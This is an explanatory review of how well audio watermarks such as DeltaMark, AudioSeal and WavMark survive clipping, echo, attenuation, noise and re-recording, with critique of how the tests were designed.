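Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026), in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, compared their own watermark, DeltaMark, with two established ones, AudioSeal and WavMark. Each carries a 16-bit message. The researchers marked 2,000 three-second speech clips, altered them, and measured how often the software still detected the mark and how often it recovered the whole message without an error:

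| Alteration | Measure | DeltaMark | AudioSeal | WavMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | exact message | 97.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Clipping | exact message | 97.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Clipping | mark detected | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Echo | exact message | 83.1% | 99.8% | 64.0% |
| Echo | mark detected | 100% | 99.8% | 92.0% |

Clipping did almost no harm. DeltaMark's drop of 0.3 percentage points is about six clips out of 2,000. But the test was mild. The clips peaked at 0.95 of full scale and the software cut off everything above 0.5, which is less than 6 dB of clipping, so only the loudest parts of each clip would have changed. Cubic distortion changes the waveform at every level, though only slightly at low ones, so this result is encouraging but doesn't show how well a watermark would survive it.

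Echo did more damage, mostly to the message rather than to detection. If bit errors are independent, a watermark with 97% bit accuracy yields the full 16-bit message only about 61% of the time. The detection figure is enough for checking whether a recording is generated, but tracing it to a particular user or model requires the whole message.

The echo had a constant delay of a third of a second, more than three times the longest delay in the *Speech Robust Bench* chorus. The copies in a chorus are also slightly out of tune, so the watermarks in them are slightly stretched. The echo result doesn't show whether this stretching would make them less likely to be mistaken for the original watermark or harder for the software to ignore.

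Training explains only part of the pattern. DeltaMark was trained on both clipping and echo, although the test versions were harsher. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) report in *SoK* that AudioSeal and WavMark were both trained on echo, and they don't list clipping among the training alterations for either. Both still survived the clipping perfectly, while WavMark lost more than a third of its messages to echo, despite reportedly being trained on it.

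Loudness matching matters in watermark tests, as it does in other distortion tests. Reducing the clips to a tenth of their amplitude cut exact recovery to 58.8% for DeltaMark and 35.3% for AudioSeal, although WavMark stayed at 98.9%.

The test should also include unmarked recordings. With white noise added 20 dB below the speech, DeltaMark wrongly detected a watermark in 15.1% of unmarked clips, up from 1.1%. An audio effect could cause the same error and make a real person's recording look generated.

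Wen and colleagues ran a much broader test, with nine watermarks and 22 kinds of alteration, and found that no watermark survived every alteration. The test included no chorus, flanger, waveshaping or DC offset. The closest alterations were bitcrushing and impulse responses.

They also played watermarked recordings through a laptop's loudspeaker and re-recorded them with its microphone half a metre away, which adds reflections, background noise and some loudspeaker distortion. Only WavMark and the Timbre watermark survived well. The others, including AudioSeal, had a bit accuracy little better than the 50% expected from guessing. At 2.5 and 5 metres, bit accuracy was below 60% for most watermarks.

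WavMark did better than AudioSeal in the re-recording test but worse in the echo test, where AudioSeal recovered nearly every message and WavMark fewer than two thirds. The re-recording test used only five clips per watermark, so its percentages are uncertain, but the gap between near-perfect recovery and guessing is large. A test with a single clean echo is evidently a poor guide to how well a watermark survives re-recording in a real room, and it may be just as poor a guide to how well one survives chorus.
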